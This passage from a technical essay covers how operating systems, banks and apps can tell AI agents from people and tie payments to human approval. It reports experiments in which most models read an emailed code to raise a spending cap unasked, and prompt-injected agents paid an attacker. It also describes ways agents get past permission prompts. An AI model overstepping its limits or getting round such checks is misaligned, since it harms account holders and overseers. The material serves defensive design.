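macOS keeps its consent dialogs on the user's desktop. When an app first asks for the camera or the microphone, a system process draws the dialog, and macOS is designed to ignore synthetic clicks on it. The agent may be able to see the question but should not be able to answer "Allow". Researchers have found flaws in protections of this kind on more than one operating system.

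| Prompt | What it is meant to refuse | What can still answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, ordinary desktop | Input from programs at a lower integrity level | UIAccess programs; an external keyboard |
| Windows, secure desktop | Input from programs on the user's desktop | Assistive technology running on the secure desktop; an external keyboard |
| macOS consent dialog | Synthetic clicks from other programs | Apple's own assistive technology; an external keyboard |

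An external agent like the one in *HIDAgent* can see these prompts and press their buttons as a person would. If a prompt asks for a password or fingerprint instead of a click, the agent also needs the password or a matching fingerprint.

The secure desktop makes computers harder to use for people whose assistive technology is software. A screen reader running on the user's desktop can't work on the secure desktop, so Windows has to start a separate copy there, which may lack the user's voice settings or extra components. If someone controls the computer through a less common program, Windows may not start any copy of it there, and the user then has to ask another person to press the button.

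When the operating system successfully refuses an agent's input, the agent usually stalls because its clicks have no effect or its screenshots come back empty. A well-designed agent then tells the user that a prompt is waiting. If the refusal fails, the only sign may be a new permission in the settings that nobody remembers giving. Administrators should therefore compare the list of permissions before and after testing an agent.

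Secure desktop prompts protect decisions controlled by the operating system. A bank can't normally use one to display "Pay 2,400 euros", so a payment needs other protection, such as hardware-backed approval.

### Permissions that follow from a user's gesture

Permission prompts interrupt people, who get used to agreeing to them. Two research systems were designed to infer permission from actions people already take. Both depend on recognising a genuine user gesture, so they show what changes when an agent has accessibility control.

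*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed access control gadgets, which are buttons that belong to the operating system but appear inside applications. A video-calling app, for example, would place the system's camera button in its own window. When the user pressed it, the system would give the app access to the camera without a separate permission prompt. The system had to make sure that the app had not covered or disguised the button, and that the press came from the user.

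The team built the design into a research operating system. They reviewed published vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox that had given attackers access to users' resources, and judged that the design would have prevented most of them. Most of the popular Android apps they examined could have obtained what they needed through gadgets. In surveys, many smartphone users already expected an app to access such resources only in response to something they did. These results support the design for apps that people operate themselves, the only kind the team had to consider.

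Developers would have had to rebuild their applications around the gadgets. Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda (2016) avoided this in *Overhaul*, a system for existing Linux programs under X11. Overhaul records when each program last received input from the user's hardware. If the program then tries to use the microphone, camera, clipboard or screen contents, Overhaul allows it only if that input was very recent, within about two seconds in the prototype. It ignores input that programs create through X11's own functions, so malware cannot gain access to the camera by faking a click. It also alerts the user when a program uses a protected device.

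Existing applications mostly worked unchanged in the tests, with little loss of speed. In a small usability study, most participants noticed when a hidden program tried to use the camera. In a trial lasting several weeks, Overhaul kept test spyware from accessing the resources it protected. The rule also blocked some legitimate actions, such as a delayed screenshot, because the user's last click was too old by then.

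An agent with accessibility control breaks the premise of both designs. If the system counts accessibility actions as the user's, the agent can press the camera gadget, and the system will grant the camera as though the user had pressed it. Malware with the same permission can do this too. If the system counts only hardware input, as Overhaul does, it refuses the agent, but it also refuses a person who starts a call by voice or through a screen reader's "press" action. Overhaul would block the microphone because it would find no recent hardware input in the calling program.

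Timing also causes a problem when a person and an agent share one program. If the customer is reading a news site in one browser tab while the agent works in another, Overhaul counts each of the customer's clicks as recent input to the browser, so it could allow a request that the agent triggers within the next two seconds. Overhaul's record of the click is accurate, but the click had nothing to do with the request.

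With a signed source label, a gadget could grant camera access at once when a screen reader or switch program relays a person's press. If the label identified an agent, the gadget could hold the request and ask the person to confirm it through their usual input method. The label would have to cover semantic actions, because in both cases the gadget may receive only a request to "press".

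## Limiting agents from inside an application

A bank can limit agents from inside its own app, even if the operating system doesn't label their button presses. It can declare which parts of the app agents may read or operate, though this works only if someone enforces the declaration. It can also infer from the behaviour in a session whether a human is acting. This doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, but it will sometimes mistake a person for an agent.

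### Marking parts of a screen as off limits

On Android, a developer can mark a single element as sensitive with the attribute `accessibilityDataSensitive`. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google provides this defence in Android 16 because some apps misuse the accessibility interface to read passwords and financial details from the screen or to inject touches. Android hides a marked element from any accessibility service that has not declared itself an accessibility tool, so the service cannot read the element's text or request its actions. The TalkBack screen reader declares itself one, so blind customers who use it notice no difference.

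A bank has to choose carefully which parts of its payment form to restrict to declared accessibility tools. If it restricts the whole form, an agent that works through an accessibility service can't fill it in, or read the amount back and notice that it says 2,400 euros instead of 240. If the bank restricts only the final "Send" button, the agent can prepare the payment and check its own work, but a person has to press the button and still needs to read the amount first. A woman who pays her invoices with one switch can press it too, because her switch-control program is a declared tool.

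The attribute depends on truthful declarations, and an app from outside Google's store can make a false one. It also restricts only accessibility services, not a preinstalled assistant with its own privileges or an agent that connects as a USB keyboard. Developers should test a marked button with both a semantic action and a gesture aimed at its position, because an agent that cannot find the button in the accessibility tree may try to tap it where it appears on screen.

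An Android app can also set `FLAG_SECURE` on a window, which keeps the window's contents out of screenshots and screen recordings but removes nothing from the accessibility tree. The flag affects everyone who captures the screen, including a customer who wants to save a picture of a receipt.

The two measures therefore cover different agents. `FLAG_SECURE` alone could still let an agent that works mainly through the accessibility interface read the amount from the tree, while `accessibilityDataSensitive` alone could still let an agent that relies on screenshots read it from the picture.

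Blocking screenshots can also harm disabled people. Some assistive tools describe unlabelled images by analysing a screenshot, and a blind person may send a screenshot to a sighted friend to ask what it shows. A bank that sets the flag should give everything in the window a proper text label.

### Why hiding the tree hides it from blind users

Windows has no equivalent of Android's attribute. A developer there could remove sensitive text from the accessibility tree, but this would hide it from screen readers as well as agents, because both read the same tree through the same interface and the application can't tell from a request which of them sent it. If the application removed a button's name, for example, a blind customer would hear only "button" and couldn't tell whether it sends the payment or cancels it.

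An empty accessibility tree can make a bank's whole application unusable for a blind customer, and it may breach the accessibility rules that apply to the bank. An agent loses much less because it can take a screenshot.

Android avoids this problem because the operating system can identify which service is requesting the accessibility tree and filter the tree for each one. But some disabled people depend on programs that Google does not count as accessibility tools. A blind person who uses a general agent to read and operate their phone would lose access to every marked element. The bank should mark as few elements as possible and check that this person can complete the marked step another way, such as with TalkBack.

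### The Doubao phone

Chinese app companies have publicly disputed whether an agent may operate their apps without their agreement. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 with a preview version of an assistant called Doubao, which could open other apps, compare prices and place an order. Within days, apps including WeChat and Taobao were forcing users of the phone out, according to udn's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*.

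*ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis showing that the phone's assistant could use INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that Android reserves for system software. The assistant therefore did not depend on Android's accessibility interface, and an app could not expect `accessibilityDataSensitive` to keep it out. This helps explain why the companies blocked the phone instead.

ChinaZ's *豆包手机助手调整AI操作手机能力* reported that on 5 December Doubao withdrew its assistant's ability to operate banking and online payment apps, although sensitive actions already required the user's authorisation. Doubao also put limits on using the assistant to collect rewards that apps offer their users, and suspended it in some competitive games.

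The argument continued on 26 January 2026, when Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told employees that sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible. Doubao replied that it acted only with users' authorisation, encrypted the data in transit, and did not store screen contents in the cloud or train on them. World Journal reported both statements in *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式*.

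A month later, videos circulated in which a hostile email or text message took over the assistant. In a statement reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包：惡意傳播並誇大風險*, Doubao accused the people behind the videos of exaggerating the risk and said it had strengthened its protection against the method they showed. It also said the attack worked only if the user asked the assistant to look at the message, which is a weak defence because reading messages is an ordinary request.

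#### A protocol for refusing

On 14 September 2026, Doubao released a consumer version of the assistant and published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), through which an app's developer can allow or refuse automated operation. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*, Doubao promised not to operate apps that refused and opened a 30-day notice period. The new version also had a dedicated key with a fingerprint reader that let the owner start a task without unlocking the phone separately. The fingerprint does not count as approval of any order or payment the assistant makes later.

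萬 explains in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that during the 30-day notice period, Doubao would in principle not operate any app whose developer had not expressly agreed. Afterwards, it would gradually begin to operate apps whose developers had not expressly refused, according to each app's level of risk. 최 reports in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동* that developers can still refuse at any time.

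SAEP also lets developers set narrower limits, such as blocking the assistant from reading sensitive pages, simulating input, changing settings, or taking specific actions like publishing and deleting. A bank could in principle let the assistant find a branch but not fill in a transfer.

Doubao enforces all this itself, maintaining the list of refusals that its own assistant has to obey. None of these reports describes an outside body that checks compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Doubao has commercial reasons to keep its promise, since the app companies have already shown they can lock its users out. But SAEP does not bind malware or agents from other companies.

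When the notice period ended on 14 October, Doubao listed 155 apps that had refused. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66 and Alibaba's group for 23. A week later, the list had grown to 166, and Doubao announced that it was restricting the assistant's use of financial apps, including banking, payment and credit apps. Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* reports that the list applied to only two phones, the M153 and the newer NaviX Ultra.

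#### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Security concerns explain the banks' refusals well. Industry analysts quoted by Lianhe Zaobao pointed out that an assistant reading the screen may see verification codes, that a mistaken transfer or share trade may be hard to reverse, and that China lacks settled rules on who bears the loss. The customer's consent does not solve these problems, because a customer can authorise Doubao to operate the phone but can't decide for the bank who pays if the assistant sends ten times the right sum.

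Ma's objection is also serious for a messaging app. Doubao promises not to store screen contents or train on them, but the contents still reach its servers, and a chat includes messages from people who never agreed to that.

For many of the other apps, money is a better explanation. Shopping platforms earn much of their income by charging merchants for advertisements and higher placement in search results. 萬 argues that if an assistant searches and compares products, it takes over much of the platforms' influence on what people buy, and merchants may start paying the assistant's owner instead. ByteDance runs its own advertising and shopping businesses, so platforms that allowed its assistant would be helping a competitor.

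The list fits this explanation. It includes the game Honor of Kings, the AI products DeepSeek and Kimi, and the map service Amap, where a mistaken search does little harm. Tencent and Alibaba together make up 57 per cent of the list. A shop worried only about payments could have used SAEP's narrower limits to block the payment page and leave its search open.

Alibaba also has no general objection to agents. Its Qwen assistant can compare prices, book hotels and order food across Alibaba's own apps, including Taobao and Alipay, according to World Journal's *中國AI代理熱 引爆平台生態戰*. Tencent has given AI access to mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat, and is working with phone makers on assistants that can use some WeChat functions with authorisation.

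Yet these arrangements have real security advantages, whatever the motive for them. Qwen calls functions that the apps provide for it and keeps a full audit log, so the apps can detect that an agent is acting. They can't detect this from Doubao's simulated taps. A company might also refuse SAEP's narrower limits because it does not trust a competitor to enforce them. But an agent that relies on agreements can operate only the apps whose owners have signed them. StepFun's STEPX Neo has agreements with nearly 100 companies, mostly for tasks such as travel and tickets, while Doubao's method could in theory work in most phone apps.

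A disabled user loses the same help whether a company refuses an agent for security or for profit. If the woman with one switch relied on Doubao to write her WeChat messages, Tencent's refusal would force her to go back to scanning the keyboard. A company that has good reasons to refuse general agents should still offer her an authorised route.

### Signal's screenshot block and Meta's Muse

Signal is an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, so it has less commercial reason than a shopping platform to keep agents out. Its encryption protects messages on their way between phones, but an agent can read them on the screen after the app has decrypted them.

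Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Meta employee complained in an internal post that Muse had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. She did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

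Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. It took the text from notifications on Android and combined the accessibility interface with screenshots on a Mac, but the same requests failed on an iPhone. Muse has a tool called Connector for linking other apps, but in both successful tests it used permissions from its initial setup instead.

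Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly granted. It later told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse than the public does (UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*). That might account for some of the employees' complaints, but it does not explain the tests by people outside Meta, who presumably had the public version.

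Meta's statement about permissions may be accurate without addressing the complaint. Someone who lets an agent read notifications has agreed to broad access, perhaps with delivery updates in mind, but not necessarily to the agent reading their sister's private messages.

#### What Signal blocked

On 20 November, Signal announced protections against the assistants built into phones. Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), explained in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that Siri AI and Google's Gemini capture what is on the screen to answer questions and carry out tasks, and that Signal has no control over the text once it is captured.

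On iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots of the app by default through a setting called "Block Siri AI". When a Help Net Security reporter took a screenshot with the setting on, the image showed only Signal's logo on a white background (*Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, 2026). Users can turn the setting off or pause it for ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*.

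On Android, Signal turns on its existing "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Signal would have preferred to detect when a user tries to take an ordinary screenshot and offer to lift the block, but many manufacturers' versions of Android provide no reliable way to detect the attempt once screenshots are off. The current approach allows ordinary screenshots until Signal detects an assistant, but it gives no protection against an assistant that Signal fails to detect.

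Signal could not offer the same protection on the Mac. macOS has controls against continuous screen recording, but Signal found that they do not apply to single screenshots. It advised people to exclude its app from Siri in the system settings, but this has no effect on Muse.

Whittaker acknowledged that the protections were incomplete, since an agent might find message content in files on the device. Blocking screenshots would not have stopped Muse's access on Android either, because the text had already left the app in a notification. Users can prevent this by setting Signal to leave message text out of notifications. Banks should likewise leave verification codes and account balances out of theirs.

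Apple's changes in the macOS 27.3 beta restricted the route Muse had used on the Mac, but the new override permission offers similar powers with more warnings, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*.

#### An opt-out for every app

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to exclude an app from AI access to its screen, files and notifications without damaging the app's main functions. Whittaker objected that agents were using accessibility settings, which were meant to empower people, as "a skeleton key". An opt-out enforced by the operating system would be much stronger than SAEP because it could restrict every agent that uses the system's interfaces.

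An app-wide opt-out would also give a shopping platform a stronger way to exclude its competitors' agents, and the Doubao list suggests that many companies would use it. Disabled people who rely on general agents would then lose access to all those companies' apps. An opt-out for individual screens or elements would do less harm. A messaging app could protect its chats and a bank could protect its payment button, but a shop would have to explain why its product search needed the same protection.

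The measures described so far differ mainly in who enforces them:

| Measure | What it blocks | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accessibilityDataSensitive` | Access to marked elements by services not declared as accessibility tools | Android | Screenshots; assistants with system privileges; external keyboards |
| `FLAG_SECURE` | Screenshots and recordings of a window, including the user's own | Android | The accessibility tree; notifications |
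| Removing text from the accessibility tree | Reading by any program, including screen readers | The application | Screenshots |
| SAEP refusal | Operation of the app, or of chosen functions, by Doubao | Doubao | All other agents |
| Signal's "Block Siri AI" | Screenshots of chats on iOS 27, including the user's own | Signal | Files; notifications |

### Inferring from behaviour whether a human is acting

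An app can also look for agents that ignore its declarations. Behavioural detection compares the input in a session with patterns typical of people. On a phone, the app can examine touch, timing and motion without asking the user to do anything.

Touch signals describe contact with the screen. When a person swipes, the finger follows a slight arc and changes speed. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded people and several current agents using 21 apps and found that the agents' swipes were usually straight lines. Human taps mostly lasted between 0.05 and 0.10 seconds, while the agents' taps had almost no duration.

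Timing signals include the pauses between actions. People often act again almost immediately and occasionally stop for a long time, whereas an agent must send a screenshot to a model and wait for the answer before each step. One agent in the study typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds, and another for 50 to 80. Two standard classifiers used such differences to distinguish unmodified agents from people, with accuracies of about 98 and 99.5 per cent.

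Motion signals come from the phone's accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation. A finger tapping a hand-held phone usually jolts it slightly, but a touch injected by software does not, so a detector can look for touches without matching movement.

These signals are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures suggest. Zhu and colleagues (2026) and Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) both found that agents can imitate them, most fully when the agents have system privileges. A bank should therefore not accept human-looking behaviour as proof that the user is present.

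A detector that learned only from ordinary touches could make the opposite error and mistake a person with atypical input for an agent. A phone fixed to a wheelchair may barely move when its owner presses a switch. Switch scanning adds long, regular pauses between actions. A blind customer's press through TalkBack may give the app no touch to measure. The human participants in *Turing Test on Screen* were young, middle-aged and elderly people, with no separate group of people who use assistive technology.

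### How many flags are people?

Even an accurate detector can flag many people when agents are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 sessions in a month and agents operate 2 per cent of them. A good detector might catch 95 per cent of the agent sessions and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the human ones, or 9,800 sessions.

| | Agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
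| Flagged | 19,000 | 9,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |

Of the 28,800 flags, 9,800 are people, or about one in three. The detector makes few mistakes about any one person, but there are 49 times as many human sessions as agent sessions. If *a* is the share of sessions that agents operate, *d* the share of agents the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are people is

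*f*(1 − *a*) / [*f*(1 − *a*) + *d a*]

The result depends heavily on *a*, which the bank will rarely know well. If agents operated only 0.2 per cent of the sessions, the same detector would flag 1,900 agents and 9,980 people, so 84 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Reducing false flags helps more than catching more agents. In the original example, cutting the false-flag rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave 980 people wrongly flagged, so about one flag in twenty would be wrong.

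The average error rate also doesn't show which customers are wrongly flagged. If the errors fell at random, a customer with 20 sessions a month would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag. But a customer who uses switch control produces the same unusual signals in every session, so the detector may flag nearly all of them. The bank needs to measure the error rate separately for customers who use assistive technology.

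Even a correct flag does not establish wrongdoing. Many of the 19,000 agents may be doing exactly what the bank's customers asked, and the detector can't distinguish them from an agent that has misread an invoice.

If the bank refuses every flagged payment, it turns away thousands of people and many welcome agents. If it instead asks the customer to approve the payee and the amount, a wrongly flagged person loses a few seconds, provided they can answer with their own assistive technology. The 1,000 agents the detector missed would avoid this step, so the bank should require the same approval for any large payment, flagged or not.

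## Tying a sensitive action to a person who is present

A bank could add a dialog to its payment form with the text "Pay 240 euros?" and the buttons "Confirm" and "Cancel". The dialog may help a customer catch a mistyped amount, but it doesn't show that a customer saw the question. An agent that can press "Send" can usually press "Confirm" by the same route, and the bank receives the same press whether it came from the customer or the agent.

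Many services send a one-time code by email or text message instead, which protects the user only if the agent can't read the inbox. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues tested this in *I-HITL* (2026) with Circle's agent wallets, which let an agent spend USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, up to a cap the owner sets. To raise the cap, someone has to enter a code that Circle emails to the owner.

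The team gave ten models a wallet and access to the owner's email, and asked them to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each. The daily cap was also 0.01 USDC, so the models could pay only one. Nobody attacked them, and the task did not mention the cap. In 20 runs per model, nine of the ten models at least once read the code from the inbox and raised the cap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised it to 5 USDC and told the user afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 never raised it. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices.

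The task told the models that they were working "autonomously without human supervision", which may have made them more likely to solve the problem alone. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it shows that the protection from an emailed code can depend entirely on the model's restraint. In another experiment, the models were asked only to summarise the inbox while an attacker sent messages posing as the user. Five of the ten raised the cap and paid the attacker in at least one run. Circle now warns users not to give an agent unrestricted access to that inbox.

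### Building a check that the agent cannot answer

A stronger check starts with a gesture the agent cannot make, such as touching the contact on a security key or scanning a fingerprint on a sensor that reports directly to secure hardware. Pressing Enter is not enough, because software can create the same keystroke. Some people cannot make a given gesture, so the service also needs an accessible alternative that is equally hard for software to imitate.

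The bank's server can't observe the gesture, and an agent could fake a message saying it happened. The hardware therefore holds a private key and signs with it only after the gesture. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key. At enrolment, the bank also needs evidence that the private key is in such hardware, because otherwise the agent could enrol a key of its own.

A valid signature shows that somebody made the gesture, but that person may have seen a false message. If the agent controls the laptop's screen, it can display 240 euros while requesting a signature for 2,400. The customer needs a trusted display, such as the screen of a separate device. Operating systems protect some of their own prompts in a similar way, but a bank can't normally show payment details in them.

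The signature must also cover the payee and the amount so that nobody can apply the approval to a different payment, a requirement called approval binding. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that a screen can change between an agent's observation and its action, so the bank should take these details from the payment it is about to make, not from the agent's description of it.

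If the bank accepted a correct approval more than once, an agent that kept a copy could pay the same invoice again the next day. To prevent this, the bank includes a random number, called a nonce, and an expiry time in each request, and accepts each approval only once.

### Tying network requests to typing and clicking

Two older research systems show the difference between detecting a gesture and finding out what the person meant by it. Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues built *Not-a-Bot* (2009) to separate people's traffic from the traffic of hijacked computers. A small trusted program, the attester, ran beneath the operating system in the layer that manages virtual machines, where it could observe the physical keyboard and mouse. When an application wanted to send an email or a web request, the attester signed a statement for it only if somebody had typed or clicked very recently. The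 receiving server could then prioritize that email or request.

The team combined keyboard and mouse records from 328 users at Intel with records of spam, click fraud and attacks that flood a server with requests. They estimated that Not-a-Bot would remove more than 92 per cent of the spam that got past a well-tuned filter, without flagging any legitimate email. The approach suits spam because a spammer must send many messages, and the attester limits how many can go out with each burst of typing. But a fraudulent payment needs only one signed statement, and the attester would sign it if an agent paid in a background window while the customer was typing an email.

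*Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) checked the content of the request. It ran the user's desktop in a virtual machine and its own monitoring software outside it. This software drew a trusted copy of the text over the application's text fields, so the user saw exactly what Gyrus had recorded. When the user clicked "Send" with the physical mouse, Gyrus treated the displayed text as the user's intent and let matching traffic leave the computer.

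In tests with email, instant messaging, social networking and online payments, Gyrus blocked the malware the team tried and was fast enough for everyday desktop use. It would also catch an amount that changed between the click and the network, because the outgoing 2,400 would not match the displayed 240. But someone had to describe each application to Gyrus, including which fields mattered and how they appeared in the traffic. Like Overhaul, Gyrus would exclude a customer who presses "Send" through a screen reader.

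### WebAuthn, step by step

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys and the most widely available way to get a signature that depends on a gesture. Its third version became a finished standard on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026). The signing device, called the authenticator, may be a security key, a phone or a secure chip in a laptop. At enrolment, it creates a key pair for the bank's website, keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one.

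When the bank later wants a response from the customer, the process goes as follows:

1. The bank's server generates a random challenge and sends it to the page, stating whether it requires user verification.
2. The browser puts the challenge in a record called the client data and adds the website's address. The page cannot choose this address, so a false banking site can't get a response that the real bank will accept.
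3. The authenticator asks for a gesture, such as a touch. For user verification, it also asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The authenticator creates its own record, the authenticator data. This contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the site's identifier, a signature counter and several flags. One flag records that it tested for user presence, and another that it verified the user.
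5. The authenticator signs both records together:

   *signature* = Sign(*private key*, *authenticator data* ‖ SHA-256(*client data*))

Here ‖ means "followed directly by", and SHA-256 is the hash function.
6. The bank checks the signature, the challenge, the website's address and identifier, and the flags. If the authenticator uses a counter, the bank also checks that it has increased.

Only the verification flag is evidence that the enrolled account holder responded. A bank that needs verification should require it in the request and check the flag in the response, because an authenticator can skip verification when the request only lists it as preferred.

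Both flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. Some password managers store passkeys in software and ask for approval with an ordinary on-screen button, which an agent may be able to press. A bank that relies on the gesture should accept only authenticators that provide attestation, a statement signed by the manufacturer about what kind of device holds the key. This excludes many passkeys that customers already use to log in, so the bank may need a separate enrolment for payments.

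A valid response from a suitable authenticator proves that the key enrolled for this site signed this challenge after somebody made the gesture. In a draft, the web standards body W3C (2025) described this as proof of the registered user's "presence and consent", but the user is consenting to the use of the key. Corbado's *passkey signing* makes the same distinction between logging in and signing a document. If the challenge is just a random number, nothing in the response refers to a payment, so it doesn't show whether the customer touched the key to approve 240 euros, to approve 2,400 or to log in.

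If the bank makes the challenge a hash of the payment details and a random number, the security key's signature covers the amount, and changing the amount afterwards makes the check fail. But a key without a screen cannot show the customer what it is signing, so the customer has to rely on the laptop, where the agent may be displaying a different amount.

Secure Payment Confirmation, a related web standard, puts the payee and amount in the signed client data and has the browser display them before the customer approves. This prevents a shop's web page from displaying one amount and submitting another. It offers less protection against software that controls the browser or the operating system, because the browser still displays the payment details.

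### Android's presence-bound keys and Protected Confirmation

Since version 9, Android has given developers two ways to require a physical act before a key can be used. The simpler is a presence-bound key, which a developer requests with `setUserPresenceRequired()`. The phone's secure hardware must then itself detect that someone is present before it signs with the key. It can do this through a button wired directly to the secure chip, as long as the phone's main processor can't imitate a press. A password typed on the touchscreen doesn't count, because Android handles the typing outside the secure hardware.

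Phones don't have to support presence-bound keys, so an app must handle a failure to create one. Authentication-bound keys are more widely supported and require the user to authenticate, for example with a fingerprint. The developer should require authentication for every signature, because if the key stays usable for some minutes after the phone is unlocked, an agent can request a signature through the app during that time.

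Both kinds of key have the same limitation as a security key without a screen. The secure hardware can confirm that somebody made the gesture, but it has no record of what the screen displayed at the time.

Protected Confirmation was designed to provide that record. The app supplies a short text such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?", the example in Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation*. Software in the trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from Android, displays the text and waits for the user's answer. If the user agrees, the phone returns a block of data containing the displayed text and the bank's nonce. The app signs the block with a key that works only for confirmed messages and sends it to the bank.

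The bank has to check the signature, the key's attestation and the nonce, then compare the displayed text with the payment. The comparison is essential because the block can also carry extra data that the customer never saw, and the customer has not approved an amount that appears only in that data.

Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* requires the display and input to remain trustworthy even if an attacker controls the operating system's kernel. No component that the kernel controls may be able to send a signal on the wire from a physical confirmation button. The prompt must ignore input for at least the first second, so that someone who was already tapping doesn't accept it by accident. It must cancel if it can't show the whole text, and screen-sharing programs must not display or answer it.

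Few designs for ordinary phones protect a payment as well as Android Protected Confirmation, but a bank can't count on a customer's phone supporting it. The feature was optional when Google (2018) introduced it, and the Pixel 3 phones were the first to support it. A later code change, Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, announced its retirement. Manufacturers had to maintain their own display code for each device, which was expensive, and few app developers had adopted the feature. The same change described authentication-bound keys as less secure but more widespread.

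Its status since then is unclear. OmniROM, a variant of Android, has a copy of a later change that reversed the deprecation to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation" (OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*). The reference page for developers, updated in February 2026, does not mark the feature as deprecated, but Breckenridge and colleagues described it as deprecated in October 2026, citing Android's documentation. A developer should call `isSupported()` on the phones that customers use and expect it to return false on many of them.

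Even on a supported phone, confirmation prompts may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, according to Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*. A blind customer who uses TalkBack, or a customer whose agent runs as an accessibility service, could therefore be unable to approve a payment this way.

### Inalienable Human-in-the-Loop

Breckenridge and colleagues asked which kinds of device can support a trustworthy approval. Their standard, *inalienable human-in-the-loop* (I-HITL), requires the service to be able to distinguish a person's approval from an agent's even if the agent has taken over the computer the person is using.

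#### The parties and their channels

The model has a human, a platform that the agent controls, and a service such as a bank. It may also include a trusted entity, such as a device with its own screen and buttons. The human cannot reach the service directly, so every message must go through the platform or the trusted entity.

Each channel between two parties has one of four labels:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
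|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can delay or delete messages on any of them, so it can always prevent a payment. The model covers only whether the agent can get one approved.

An I-HITL protocol must have two properties. *Completeness* means that the service accepts the approval when everyone follows the protocol and the human agrees. *Approval-binding* means that the service never accepts a proof for a message unless the human was shown a request for that message and approved it. If *v* is the service's verification key, *m* the message and *π* the proof, then

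Verify(*v*, *m*, *π*) = 1 implies Approved(*m*) = 1

This is slightly broader than approval binding as a cryptographic link, because it also requires that the human saw the message.

#### Why a computer under the agent's control is not enough

The first main result is that no protocol with only a human, a platform and a service can have both properties. In the model, the human starts with no secret and reads and replies only through the platform. The agent can therefore work out what the human would send when approving 2,400 euros and send it without asking. The service receives the same messages as in a real approval, so it has to accept them.

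Tools for programmers often pause an agent until somebody approves its next command, but the approval is just a signal on the same computer. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an agent with command-line access could start a second program in advance to send that signal.

#### What a trusted device has to do

Adding a trusted device does not automatically solve the problem. The second main result is that a secure protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

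- The device can show the human something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the human that the agent cannot forge.
- The device can send the service something the agent cannot forge, or receive something from the service that the agent cannot read.

There are two ways to meet the first condition. In one, the person approves the message on the device through an input that software can't operate, and the device signs it. In the other, the device privately displays the message with a fresh code, and the person types the code into the ordinary computer. With the second method, if the agent requests a payment of 2,400 euros, the device displays "Pay 2,400 euros, code 7316", and the agent can't learn the code unless the person enters it.

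A confirmation button needs a trusted display because a button press shows only that the person agreed, not what they agreed to. An ordinary security key has no such display, so it can't establish which action the person approved, even though its button and private key are well protected.

The second condition depends on how the device manages its keys. Attestation lets the service check that the device created the key. But if the owner can copy that key, the service can't tell whether the owner has given it to an agent. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish *weak* I-HITL, which holds if the human keeps the key private, from *strong* I-HITL, which holds even if the human wants to delegate approvals to the agent.

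| Device or method | Trusted display | Input that software cannot operate | Attested key | Owner cannot copy the key | I-HITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a bank token with a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a key fixed in the device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a key the owner can recover | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
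| Duo, a phone app that approves requests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Code by email or text message | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The Ledger wallet is rated strong for what its hardware could do with an app written for the purpose. The Duo entry is for its strictest settings, with the company given the benefit of the doubt on details that outsiders can't inspect.

Weak I-HITL may be enough for a bank that only wants to protect its customer from the agent. A bank needs the strong form if the customer might later claim that the agent approved the payment alone.

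#### Countersign

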